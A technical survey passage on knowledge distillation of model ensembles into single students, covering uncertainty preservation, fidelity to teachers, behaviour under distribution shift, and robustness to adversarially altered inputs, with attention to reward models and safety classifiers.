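A student with two outputs can predict both the mean of the members' scores and their variance. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, train a student to predict a probability distribution over the members' outputs. Training adjusts this distribution so that the outputs the members actually gave become as likely as possible. For reward scores and a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the loss on one answer is, apart from a constant,

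L = ½ ln s² + ((r̄ − μ)² + V) / (2s²)

where r̄ is the mean of the members' scores and V is their variance. The loss is lowest when μ = r̄ and s² = V. For answer B in the example, the student should therefore output 2 and 7.6. The developer can choose the penalty weight afterwards, which gives B a score of 1.24 at a weight of 0.1 and −1.8 at a weight of 0.5. With a penalised score as the target, each new weight would require training a new student.

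This loss has two drawbacks for reward models. On answer A, where all members agree, the loss falls without limit as s² approaches zero, so the developer has to set a minimum variance. The loss also divides errors in the mean by s², so an error of one point counts about one-fifteenth as much when the variance is 7.6 as when it is 0.5. It therefore penalizes errors in the mean least where the members disagree most, and these may be the answers that a policy learns to exploit. Training the two outputs with separate squared errors would avoid this.

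Lindqvist and colleagues tested the method on five standard regression datasets with ensembles of ten small networks. The student's typical prediction error matched the ensemble's at best and was about 20% higher at worst. On four of the five datasets, the student's uncertainty was a worse guide than the ensemble's to which predictions were wrong, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. The test didn't include an ordinary single network, so we can't calculate what share of the ensemble's gain over one the student kept.

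### Copying the spread of classifier outputs

A safety classifier can be uncertain because a prompt is ambiguous or because the prompt is unlike its training data. Ten classifiers might each give an ambiguous prompt a 50% probability of being harmful. On an unfamiliar prompt, five might give 99% and five might give 1%. The average is 50% both times, so a student trained on the average receives the same target for both prompts.

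Researchers separate the two cases with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

The first term on the right is called data uncertainty, because it reflects ambiguity or noise in the data. The second, which measures disagreement within the ensemble, is called knowledge uncertainty. Both prompts have 1 bit of total uncertainty. All of it is data uncertainty for the ambiguous prompt, while the other prompt has about 0.08 bits of data uncertainty and 0.92 bits of knowledge uncertainty.

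Alongside their test of plain distillation, Malinin and colleagues introduced Ensemble Distribution Distillation, which is designed to preserve this split. The student predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. It has a positive number αc for each class c, and these numbers sum to α₀. The average probability of class c is αc/α₀, and for a given average, a larger α₀ means closer agreement among the ensemble members. With two classes, α = (1, 1) makes every probability of harm from 0 to 100% equally likely, while α = (50, 50) puts most of the distribution between 40% and 60%.

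The student can have the same architecture as an ordinary classifier. It computes a logit zc for each class and sets αc = exp(zc), so its average prediction is the softmax of the logits, as in an ordinary classifier. Adding the same positive amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged but raises α₀, so the overall level of the logits can represent how much the members agreed.

For N inputs and J members, where πⱼc is the probability that member j gives class c, the loss is

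L = −(1/N) Σ [ln Γ(α₀) − Σc ln Γ(αc) + (1/J) Σⱼ Σc (αc − 1) ln πⱼc]

The outer sum runs over the inputs, and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-whole numbers. The loss is low when the student's Dirichlet distribution is concentrated where the members' predictions lie. After training, the same entropy formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty, with averages over the Dirichlet distribution instead of the members.

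Training is difficult at first because the ensemble members are usually very confident on familiar inputs, while an untrained student's distribution is centred on even odds, so the two barely overlap. Malinin and colleagues solved this by starting with a high temperature, which brings both towards the middle, and gradually lowering it to 1.

The table extends the test of how well uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures to three sets of training pictures. The unfamiliar pictures come from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. A score of 50 again means chance performance. The ensemble and the distribution students use disagreement to measure uncertainty, and the other models use total uncertainty.

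| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 91.3 | 75.6 | 67.5 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 94.4 | 88.4 | 69.3 |
| Student of the average | 89.0 | 73.8 | 68.7 |
| Student of the distribution | 92.2 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| Student of the average, extra pictures | 88.6 | 80.6 | 68.8 |
| Student of the distribution, extra pictures | 93.8 | 86.5 | 70.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the student of the distribution kept 64% of the ensemble's gain over the single model, while the student of the average did worse than the single model. Adding pictures from another dataset to the transfer set raised the 64% to 85%. On CIFAR-10, the student of the distribution kept 29% of the gain without extra pictures and 81% with them. Learning the distribution rather than the average had little effect on accuracy. The student of the distribution had an error rate of 7.3% on CIFAR-10, against 6.7% for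 the student of the average, but had slightly lower error rates than that student on the other two datasets.

A Dirichlet distribution can't represent some patterns of disagreement, such as a split into several camps. On unfamiliar pictures, the student was consistently more uncertain than the ensemble. This didn't hurt the test above, which depends only on the ranking of the pictures. But a safety system that sends a prompt to human review whenever disagreement passes a fixed threshold would send too many if it used the student with a threshold chosen for the ensemble.

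### When there are many classes, or little disagreement

The method fails when the number of classes is large. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) reports that training with the original loss didn't begin to converge on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, or on a translation task with 40,000 possible word pieces. The paper traces the problem to the logarithms in the loss. A class with a tiny probability has a very large negative logarithm, so matching the exact probabilities of the many irrelevant classes produces a larger training signal than matching those of the few plausible ones.

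Their fix has two parts. First, they summarise the members' predictions as a "proxy" Dirichlet distribution with the same average. If π̄c is the average probability of class c and C is the number of classes, the proxy's α₀ is approximately

(C − 1) / (2 Σc π̄c (ln π̄c − (1/J) Σⱼ ln πⱼc))

The sum in the denominator grows as the members disagree more, so the value falls. With two classes, the value is about 24.5 if two members give the same class probabilities of 60% and 40%, and about 1 if they give it 90% and 10%. Second, they train the student to minimise the KL divergence from its own distribution to the proxy. The divergence in the opposite direction has the same problem as the original loss. They also add 1 to every α, for both the student and the proxy, to keep training stable.

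With this fix, training worked on both tasks, but on the picture task the student kept less of the ensemble's gain than in the CIFAR-100 experiment. On ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen to be hard to recognise as unfamiliar, a single model scored 50.7, an ensemble of ten 62.7 and the student 53.2, so the student kept about a fifth of the gain. The proxy scored 62.9 when Ryabinin and colleagues computed it directly from the ensemble's predictions. The Dirichlet target therefore contained the information, but the student failed to learn it for these pictures.

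On three other sets of altered or unusual pictures, the student trained to copy the average separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures by total uncertainty slightly better than the student trained to copy the distribution. But the second student's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. On artistic renderings of the ImageNet classes, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 21.3 percentage points for a single model, 16.1 for the student trained on the average, 11.8 for the student trained on the distribution, and 9.8 for the ensemble.

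The choice of target made the biggest difference in translation. Ryabinin and colleagues gave an English-to-German system sentences already in German and checked whether its uncertainty flagged them as unusual. Total uncertainty from the ensemble's average prediction scored 39.5, worse than chance, while disagreement between the members, which the average doesn't contain, scored 82.4. The student trained on the average scored 35.4, close to the single model's 32.8. Disagreement from the student trained on the distribution of the members' predictions scored 70.9, keeping 77% of the ensemble's gain over the single model.

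A classifier that only chooses between "harmful" and "harmless" avoids the problem of too many classes, but the ensemble's members may still hardly disagree on the transfer set. Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, couldn't use the original method on their CIFAR-100 networks because the networks were so confident on the training pictures that distillation became unstable. Malinin and colleagues note that members usually disagree less on pictures from their own training set than on new ones. A developer who reuses the members' training data as the transfer set may therefore give the student few examples of disagreement to learn from.

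Fathullah and Gales instead produced disagreement within a single network. During training, they added random noise before the last layer, which produced several slightly different predictions, and trained the network's noise-free output to match the distribution of those predictions. When the unfamiliar pictures were photographs of house numbers, total uncertainty scored 81.8 for an ordinary network and 86.0 for this one. An ordinary ensemble of five scored 87.2, and a student trained on its average prediction scored 79.8. Fathullah and Gales also trained an ensemble of five of the new networks and distilled it into one student with a Dirichlet output. The ensemble scored 89.9 and the student 88.4, so the student kept most of the ensemble's advantage.

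### Copying how the members vary together

A separate mean and variance for each answer can hide agreement among the members about which answer is better. Suppose two answers have mean scores of 2.5 and 2, and the members' scores for each answer have a variance of 9. If the two sets of scores were independent and normally distributed, a randomly chosen member would prefer the first answer only 55% of the time. But the same means and variances could also arise if some members score every answer to this prompt higher than others do, and all of them prefer the first answer by half a point. This can realistically happen with reward models, because training on pairs of answers doesn't fix the overall level of the scores.

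Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, developed a student that can represent such patterns. In their model, a member's score for input x is

f(x) = μ(x) + φ₁(x)Z₁ + … + φq(x)Zq

The student network computes the mean μ and the q values φ₁ to φq for each input. Each member has its own numbers Z₁ to Zq, which are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and stay the same for all inputs. The variance of the scores for one input is the sum of the squared φ values. The variance of the difference between two answers' scores is the sum of the squared differences between their φ values. In the example, a single factor with φ = 3 for both answers gives each score a variance of 9 and the difference a variance of zero.

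Nobody knows the members' Z values in advance, so training alternates between two steps. The first estimates each member's Z values from its scores and the current network. The second updates the network to fit the scores better, given those estimates. Park and colleagues found that the starting point strongly affects the result, so they first train the network and the Z values together, with a penalty that keeps the Z values close to a normal distribution.

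For classifiers, a version of the latent factor model is applied to the logits. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble was right 81.4% of the time, the latent factor student 79.7%, and a student trained with the proxy Dirichlet method 67.6%. However, the Dirichlet student had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, 7.4 percentage points compared with 9.5 for the latent factor student. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, with a smaller difference in accuracy.

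Park and colleagues also distilled ensembles of four fine-tuned language models into a smaller language model on three yes-or-no tasks. Accuracy fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. On the task with the largest fall, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 17.7 points for the ensemble and 9.7 for the student. They didn't test whether the student's uncertainty could identify unfamiliar inputs. In their distribution shift experiment, they swapped the labels of CIFAR-10 pictures and retrained the last layer, which measures how easily the student adapts to a new task.

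## How the student behaves away from its training inputs

Distillation compares the student with its teacher only on the transfer set. Two students can match the teacher equally well there and still give very different scores on other inputs. Suppose a developer distils an ensemble of safety classifiers on a transfer set in which every prompt that names a poison is a request for help poisoning someone. The ensemble gives all of these prompts a high score. A student can reproduce those scores by recognising harmful intent or by reacting to the names of poisons. A student that reacts to the names will flag a dog owner who asks whether foxgloves are poisonous, and it may miss a would-be poisoner who describes a substance without naming it. Both students have the same loss, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart.

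### When new inputs resemble the transfer set

Distillation is most likely to work when the inputs in use come from the same source as the transfer set. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, prove that a student can then keep its ensemble's error rate, up to a constant factor. They study models that write an answer one token at a time and count an answer as wrong if any token is wrong. The ensemble's members train on random resamples of the same labelled data, a method called bagging, and choose each token by majority vote. A model whose answers are one token long is an ordinary classifier, so the result also covers safety classifiers that give a verdict, but not reward models that give a numerical score.

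To distil the ensemble, the developer collects fresh prompts without correct answers, has the ensemble answer them, and picks the single model that reproduces the most answers. If the ensemble is wrong on a fraction ε of prompts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the student is wrong on at most

5ε + (9/n)(d ln(2nT + 1) + ln(8/δ))

of them. Here n is the number of fresh prompts, T is the length of an answer in tokens, and d measures how flexible the student's type of model is. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows.

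The derivation of the factor of 5 assumes that some model of the student's type always answers correctly. The ensemble is wrong on a fraction ε of prompts, and this perfect model disagrees with it only on those. On the fresh prompts, the perfect model therefore disagrees at most 2ε of the time, plus a small term for chance variation in the sample. The student disagrees no more often than that, because the developer picked the model that matched the ensemble most closely. On new prompts from the same source, a standard statistical bound limits the student's disagreement to twice the rate on the sample, or 4ε, plus another small term. The student may also copy the ensemble's errors, which adds up to ε and brings the total to 5ε plus the small terms.

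This supplies the step missing from Flouro and Chadwick's argument, which covered the target but not the student. However, the guarantee is loose. If a single model is wrong on 2% of prompts and the ensemble on 1%, the upper limit on the student's error rate is at least 5%, so the proof doesn't rule out a student that is worse than the single model. The stronger part of the result is that the student's error limit falls as fast as the ensemble's as the labelled data grows, provided the developer also collects enough fresh prompts. With 10,000 labelled examples and answers of 1,000 tokens, about 160,000 fresh prompts would be enough.

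The proof doesn't cover distribution shift, because both error rates are averages over the same source of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in a rare dialect and the student gets all of these wrong. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate. If the company launches the service in a region where half the prompts are in that dialect, the student will get at least half the prompts wrong, even if the ensemble handles the dialect well.

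An experiment with 50 language models gives an idea of what a student can keep on familiar questions. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a pretrained language model, added different random noise to the weights of each, and kept the 50 that did best on a set of training questions. These 50 models answer new questions by majority vote. For distillation, the models generated 25,000 solutions to 500 training questions. Gan and Isola selected the harder examples, where more than half of eight sampled answers were wrong, and fine-tuned the original model on the solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

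| Original model | Before training | Student | Ensemble of 50 | Share of the gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 58.8 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 79.8 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 62% |

These shares are probably too high. The baseline is the original model before further training, and a single model trained in the ordinary way would have scored higher. Some of the gain also came from formatting rather than mathematics. In a similar run with the larger model, Gan and Isola found that the ensemble fixed the format of the answer on 19.0% of the test questions, where the original model had solved the problem but the automatic checker had rejected its format. The ensemble corrected a wrong solution on another 12.3%. A student can presumably learn a format from a few hundred examples more easily than it can learn to reason. The scores also measure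 accuracy on the same kind of question the student trained on, so they are not evidence of robustness.

### How closely students match their teachers

The proof by Altabaa and colleagues assumes that the developer can find the student that best matches the ensemble, which ordinary training often fails to do. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured students' accuracy and, separately, their fidelity, meaning how closely they matched their teachers. The paper's main measure of fidelity was the share of test images for which student and teacher chose the same class.

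Most of the experiments used CIFAR-100, a dataset of pictures in 100 classes. A student with the same architecture as its teacher could end up more accurate than the teacher, which means it had not copied the teacher exactly. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best training method produced a student that agreed with the ensemble on 86% of ordinary test pictures. The student therefore chose a different class on about one picture in seven, even without distribution shift.

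Even the 86% overstates how much the student copied, because two accurate models agree on many inputs without any copying. If one model is right 75% of the time and another 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues also trained students to copy a different teacher and compared them with the first teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own students did, so much of the agreement came from both models being good at the task. If a student has learned the task but not its teacher's way of doing it, there is no special reason to expect it to behave like the teacher on unfamiliar inputs.

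Stanton and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the low fidelity. Student size did not explain it, since fidelity was low even when student and teacher had identical architectures, and a larger student barely helped. They also found low fidelity with a different type of network, with the much larger ImageNet dataset, and with a text classifier for film reviews.

Adding data to the transfer set, the inputs on which the student learns to copy its teacher, let the student match the teacher closely on an easy task but helped much less on CIFAR-100. On handwritten digits, a small network reached more than 99% agreement with its teacher when the transfer set included hundreds of thousands of extra images. On CIFAR-100, training on blends of two pictures gave 86% agreement, while simple flips and crops already gave 84.5%. Adding random noise images or pictures from unrelated collections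 made the students worse on every measure.

Another test used a teacher trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students trained on the other half matched the teacher more closely than students trained on the teacher's own half, and their confidence was closer to their accuracy, but they were less accurate. Students trained on both halves combined the advantages, though their agreement with the teacher still reached only about 85%.

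The main obstacle was the training process itself, which often left the student disagreeing with its teacher even on the transfer set. A student with the same capacity as its teacher agreed with it on 95% of a transfer set that included 50,000 synthetic pictures, but agreement fell to 60% when the researchers rotated, flipped and recoloured the pictures. In a simpler experiment with smaller networks, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement only from 79% to 83%.

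The student in that experiment could have matched the teacher perfectly, because it could have had the same weights. Stanton and colleagues tried starting the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. After training, the student still matched the teacher poorly when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but reached almost 100% agreement when they made up 37.5%. Developers can't normally use this method with an ensemble, since no single set of weights is known to reproduce the average of five networks.

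Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a more varied transfer set trains the student to match the teacher on a wider range of inputs but makes each match harder to achieve. The extra variety can still be worthwhile. Students trained on rotated, flipped and recoloured pictures matched their teachers worst on the transfer set, but they matched them better on test pictures than some students that had matched more closely in training.

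The 86% figure won't carry over to reward models or safety classifiers. A classifier that chooses between "harmful" and "harmless" has far fewer ways to disagree with its teacher than one with 100 classes, and developers usually start from a pretrained language model, not from random weights. The result is more useful as a warning that high accuracy can hide a poor match, so a developer who wants to know whether a student has inherited its ensemble's behaviour has to compare their outputs directly. Closer copying did help in one respect, since the student that matched an ensemble teacher most closely always had the most reliable confidence.

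### Inputs on which the members disagree

Ensemble members disagree less on their own training data, as Malinin and colleagues noted, because they have all learned the right answers. Reusing that data as the transfer set therefore hurts even a student that copies only the average. Suppose five safety classifiers give a training prompt probabilities of harm between 99.7% and 99.9%. Their average of about 99.8% adds little to the label "harmful". On a new prompt, the same classifiers might give 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 20%. Their average of 69% contains information that a label doesn't, but the student receives it only if the prompt is in the transfer set.

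In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) studied four networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks gave almost identical predictions on training pictures but differed much more on test pictures. Students distilled on the training pictures learned little of this diversity, so the researchers altered the pictures slightly to make the networks disagree.

For each picture x, they pick one member of the ensemble at random and give every class a random weight between −1 and 1. They then work out which small change to the pixels would most increase the weighted sum of the member's class probabilities, and take a small step in that direction:

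x′ = x + η ∇(w · p(x)) / ‖∇(w · p(x))‖

Here p(x) is the list of the member's class probabilities, w is the list of random weights, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size, set to 1/255. All members then score the altered picture, and the student learns to match them. The method uses only one member to choose the change, but the others react to it differently, so their predictions move apart. Ordinary random noise left the members in agreement.

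The student in these experiments contained four subnetworks that shared most of their weights, so it was not a plain single model. Each subnetwork learned from one member of the ensemble. Sharing weights cut the number of parameters to about a quarter of the ensemble's, but this mainly saved memory, because the student still had to compute and average four predictions.

The table shows the models' accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on copies corrupted in 15 ways at five levels of severity.

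| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's architecture, no teacher | 93.4 | 80.3 | 70.4 | 52.4 |
| Student, original pictures | 94.0 | 80.5 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| Student, altered pictures | 93.9 | 81.9 | 70.5 | 53.9 |
| Ensemble of four | 94.4 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 53.9 |

On CIFAR-100, the student kept 71% of the ensemble's gain when trained on altered pictures, up from 8% without the alterations. On a measure that also accounts for confidence, it matched an ensemble of 3.3 networks, up from 1.6. On CIFAR-10, altering the pictures improved the student's probabilities but not its accuracy.

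Training the student on altered pictures had mixed results on corrupted pictures. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the student matched the ensemble's accuracy, though scores varied by about a point between runs. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it kept only 4% of the ensemble's accuracy gain, compared with 73% for ordinary distillation. Its confidence was more reliable than with ordinary distillation on both datasets. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21.6 to 10.4 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-100, close to the ensemble's 9.6, but only from 19.6 to 17.8 on corrupted CIFAR-10, where the ensemble's was 9.3. The altered pictures are very close to the originals, which may be why they prepared the student so unevenly for larger changes.

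An input on which the ensemble's members disagree isn't always useful for training the student. When Nam and colleagues altered the pictures to make the teacher wrong, as an attacker would, the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.3%, below that of ordinary distillation. The members disagree on such pictures, but they also give bad answers, which the student then learns. The unrelated pictures that harmed the students of Stanton and colleagues may have had the same problem. The student's size also limits its accuracy. When Nam and colleagues distilled the CIFAR-100 ensemble into a much smaller network, the altered pictures raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 76.0%, still far below the ensemble's 82.5%.

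This method doesn't transfer directly to reward models and safety classifiers, because they take text as input, and a developer can't change a word by 1/255 as they could a pixel value. A developer with many unlabelled prompts could instead run all the ensemble members on them and add the prompts on which the members disagree to the transfer set.

### Language models under distribution shift

In 2021, researchers tested distilled language models on unfamiliar text. The models were tiny by today's standards, and each student had a single teacher, not an ensemble. But the tests show that a student can perform almost as well as its teacher on familiar inputs and much worse on others.

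*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT-base, a Google language model with 109 million parameters, with two distilled versions of it, DistilBERT and MiniLM, which have 66 million parameters each. The researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same tasks, then tested them on ordinary examples and on examples designed to make shortcuts fail.

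One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, sentences that share many words often follow from each other, so a model can score well by counting shared words. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this fails. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. The other task was to check claims against evidence. In its shifted test set, telltale wording in the claims occurs equally often with both answers. The last row of the table is a control, a model of the same size as the students that was pretrained without a teacher. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

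| Model | Inference, familiar | Inference, shifted | Fact-checking, familiar | Fact-checking, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| Small model, no distillation | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |

DistilBERT lost about 2 points on familiar sentence pairs and almost 9 on the shifted ones, where it did little better than guessing. Judging by the control model, much of this loss seems to come from DistilBERT's small size. On familiar sentence pairs, DistilBERT kept 27% of BERT's advantage over the control and MiniLM kept 58%. On the shifted pairs, both did slightly worse than the control, so they kept none of that advantage. The pattern was weaker on a third task, recognising questions with the same meaning, where DistilBERT lost less than a point on the shifted sets.

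Du and colleagues think compressed models rely more on shortcuts. They tested this by pruning BERT (deleting its least important weights) and splitting the ordinary test examples into easy ones, which a shortcut can solve, and hard ones. Accuracy was 16.1 points lower on the hard examples than on the easy ones with 40% of the weights removed, and 22.7 points lower with 85% removed. They also cite earlier work on image classifiers in which compression hurt performance on particular images and amplified bias towards certain demographic groups.

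The researchers also proposed a remedy that estimates each training example's difficulty from how much the loss varies between pruned versions of the model, and uses this estimate to adjust the teacher's scores during distillation. They report that it improves accuracy on the shifted sets without reducing it on familiar ones.

DistilBERT and MiniLM learned from BERT on general text before being trained for any specific task. A developer distilling a safety classifier would instead train the student to copy the teacher's predictions on the task itself. *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of doing this. Its larger experiment used RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, as the teacher and DistilRoBERTa, with 82 million, as the student.

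One method, annealing, first trains the student to match scaled-down versions of the teacher's scores, then gradually moves to the full scores. Another, MATE-KD, generates new training text by hiding 30% of the words in an example and having a second language model fill them in. The second model learns to choose words that make the student's and teacher's outputs differ as much as possible, and the student then learns to match the teacher on the new text. Since most of the words stay the same, the text remains fairly close to the original examples. Li and colleagues also combined the two methods.

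On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, the student averaged 79.5 without a teacher for the tasks and 80.8 with ordinary distillation. Its average rose to 81.4 with annealing, 82.7 with generated text and 83.9 with both. The teacher averaged 85.3, so using both closed 76% of the gap between the teacher and the student trained without one, while ordinary distillation closed 22%.

The shifted tests were HANS again and PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "How long is the train from Leeds to York?" and "How long is the train from York to Leeds?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

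| Model | Inference, familiar | HANS | Question pairs, familiar | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (teacher) | 90.2 | 78.2 | 91.5 | 43.3 |
| DistilRoBERTa, no teacher for the task | 83.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 34.8 |
| Student, annealing | 84.5 | 61.2 | 91.6 | 35.8 |
| Student, generated text | 86.3 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 38.3 |
| Student, both methods | 87.2 | 68.6 | 91.6 | 35.2 |

These students kept part of their teacher's robustness. With generated text and annealing combined, the student kept 51% of the teacher's advantage on HANS, about the same as the 53% it kept on familiar sentence pairs. With generated text alone it kept 26% on HANS, and with annealing alone it kept 13%. This fits the idea that a student inherits more when the transfer set includes inputs on which it would otherwise differ from its teacher.

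However, the benefit depended on the task. On PAWS, the student trained with both methods kept 5% of the teacher's advantage, while the one trained with generated text alone kept 41%. All three distilled students scored slightly higher than the teacher on familiar question pairs but 5 to 8 points lower on PAWS, so testing only on familiar pairs would have missed the drop.

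## Inputs altered to fool the model

HANS and PAWS use the same test sentences for every model, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that fool one particular model, usually by making small changes to an input and watching the score. A student can match its teacher on every input in the transfer set and still be much easier to attack, because distillation compares the two models' scores but not how those scores change when the input changes.

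### Matching the scores but not the slope

Suppose an input is a single number x and the student's score is

s(x) = t(x) + 0.5 sin(πx)

where t(x) is the teacher's score. If the transfer set contains only whole numbers, the distillation loss is zero, because sin(πx) is zero at all of them. But the slope of the student's score is

s′(x) = t′(x) + 0.5π cos(πx)

When x is a whole number, the cosine is 1 or −1, so the student's slope differs from the teacher's by 0.5π, or about 1.57. If the teacher's score is flat around x = 2, moving x from 2 to 2.1 leaves the teacher's score unchanged but raises the student's by 0.15. Moving x from 2 to 2.5 raises the student's score by 0.5.

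An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the slope for all the pixels of a picture at once, which shows how to change each one to increase the model's error. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the error most, while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. In most of the experiments below, ε is 8/255 of the full brightness range. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly after such an attack.

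Small slope errors add up over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If the student's slope differs from the teacher's by 0.01 for each number, and the slopes stay constant, changing every number by 8/255 in the worst direction moves the student's score 0.96 away from the teacher's.

An error in the distilled model's slope matters only if following it leads to a large difference in score. An imitation error of 0.01 sin(50πx) has a slope of 1.57 at whole numbers, but an attacker cannot gain more than 0.01 from it. The danger comes from large errors in score between the training inputs.

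Averaging gives an ensemble some protection against small changes. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves that if an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, a change to the input moves the average no more than it moves the members on average. Suppose a change lowers three classifiers' probabilities of harm by 10, 20 and 60 points. The average falls by 30 points, less than the worst member but more than the best. The result doesn't cover majority votes or a distilled student. The student's slope, meaning how fast its output changes with the input, is the ensemble's slope plus the slope of the student's imitation error.

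### Defensive distillation

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence against altered pictures. They trained a network on labels, then distilled it at a high temperature into a second network of the same design. This "defensive distillation" resisted some attacks, but Carlini and Wagner soon broke it with stronger ones, as *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) describes.

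The defence worked by gradient masking, which hides the gradient from the attacker without making the model more robust. Suppose a model is trained at a temperature of 30, and the correct class leads by 2 after the logits are divided by 30. In use, the temperature is 1, so the lead is 60. The predicted probability is then so close to 100% that its gradient is practically zero, which gives the attacker no useful direction. The attacker can avoid this by using the gradient of the logits instead.

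Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) confirmed the failure on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. An ordinary teacher classified 94.75% of clean pictures correctly and none after a PGD attack. Its students were about as accurate on clean pictures and also scored 0% under attack. The usual way to make a teacher robust is adversarial training, which alters each training picture to fool the current model and trains it to classify the altered picture correctly.

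### Learning robustness from clean pictures

Goldblum and colleagues also distilled adversarially trained teachers, using only clean images. The student in the first row had the same design as its teacher, and the other students were MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. WideResNet is a much larger network than ResNet18, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The figures are percentages.

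| Teacher and dataset | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (same design) | 76.5 | 44.5 | 76.1 | 40.1 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | 44.5 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 45.8 | 92.5 | 5.5 |
| WideResNet with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 56.6 | 85.6 | 21.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 59.9 | 28.4 | 25.5 | 1.3 |

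An ordinary MobileNetV2 has a robust accuracy of about zero on CIFAR-10, so the student of the ResNet18 teacher kept about 86% of the gain without training on altered images. However, Goldblum and colleagues also trained a MobileNetV2 adversarially without a teacher, and it reached a robust accuracy of 46.9%. The students of the larger teachers kept much less of the gain.

In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) concluded that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 0.003 of the brightness range, their adversarially trained teacher had a robust accuracy of 59.4%. Its student had 1.5%, slightly less than the 2.0% the same network had when trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet teacher trained with TRADES had a robust accuracy of 56.68%, and its student had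 5.97%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the use of correct labels. Shao and colleagues gave the labels half the weight in the loss, while Goldblum and colleagues left them out of the experiments in the table. When Goldblum and colleagues added labels to the distillation of ResNet18 into MobileNetV2, robust accuracy collapsed:

| Weight of the labels in the loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
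|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| 1% | 82.9 | 28.4 |
| 5% | 91.6 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 92.3 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 92.1 | 2.7 |

Giving the label term that Hinton and colleagues recommended a weight of only 5% removed most of the student's robustness. The student was 15 points more accurate than its teacher on clean pictures, so it was no longer copying the teacher. It had presumably learned to use fine details that help on clean pictures but that an attacker can easily change.

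Training on labels doesn't fully explain the loss of robustness, because some students in the first table learned little robustness without them. One possible reason is that a large teacher gives almost all the probability to one class on its own training pictures, so its scores resemble labels. This would fit the adversarially trained WideResNet, whose student was 8 points more accurate than the teacher on clean pictures and had almost no robustness. It doesn't fit the CIFAR-100 student, which was far less accurate than its teacher even on clean pictures.

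### Training the student on altered pictures

Goldblum and colleagues proposed adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which trains the student to give an altered picture the score that the teacher gives the clean one. The loss on one picture is

L = αT² KL(s(x + δ), t(x)) + (1 − α) ℓ(s(x), y)

where s and t are now the softened class probabilities of the student and teacher, T is the temperature, y is the correct label, ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, and α sets the balance between copying the teacher and matching the label. The change δ is the one within the limit ε that most increases the student's classification loss. The developer searches for it again at every training step, using PGD against the current student.

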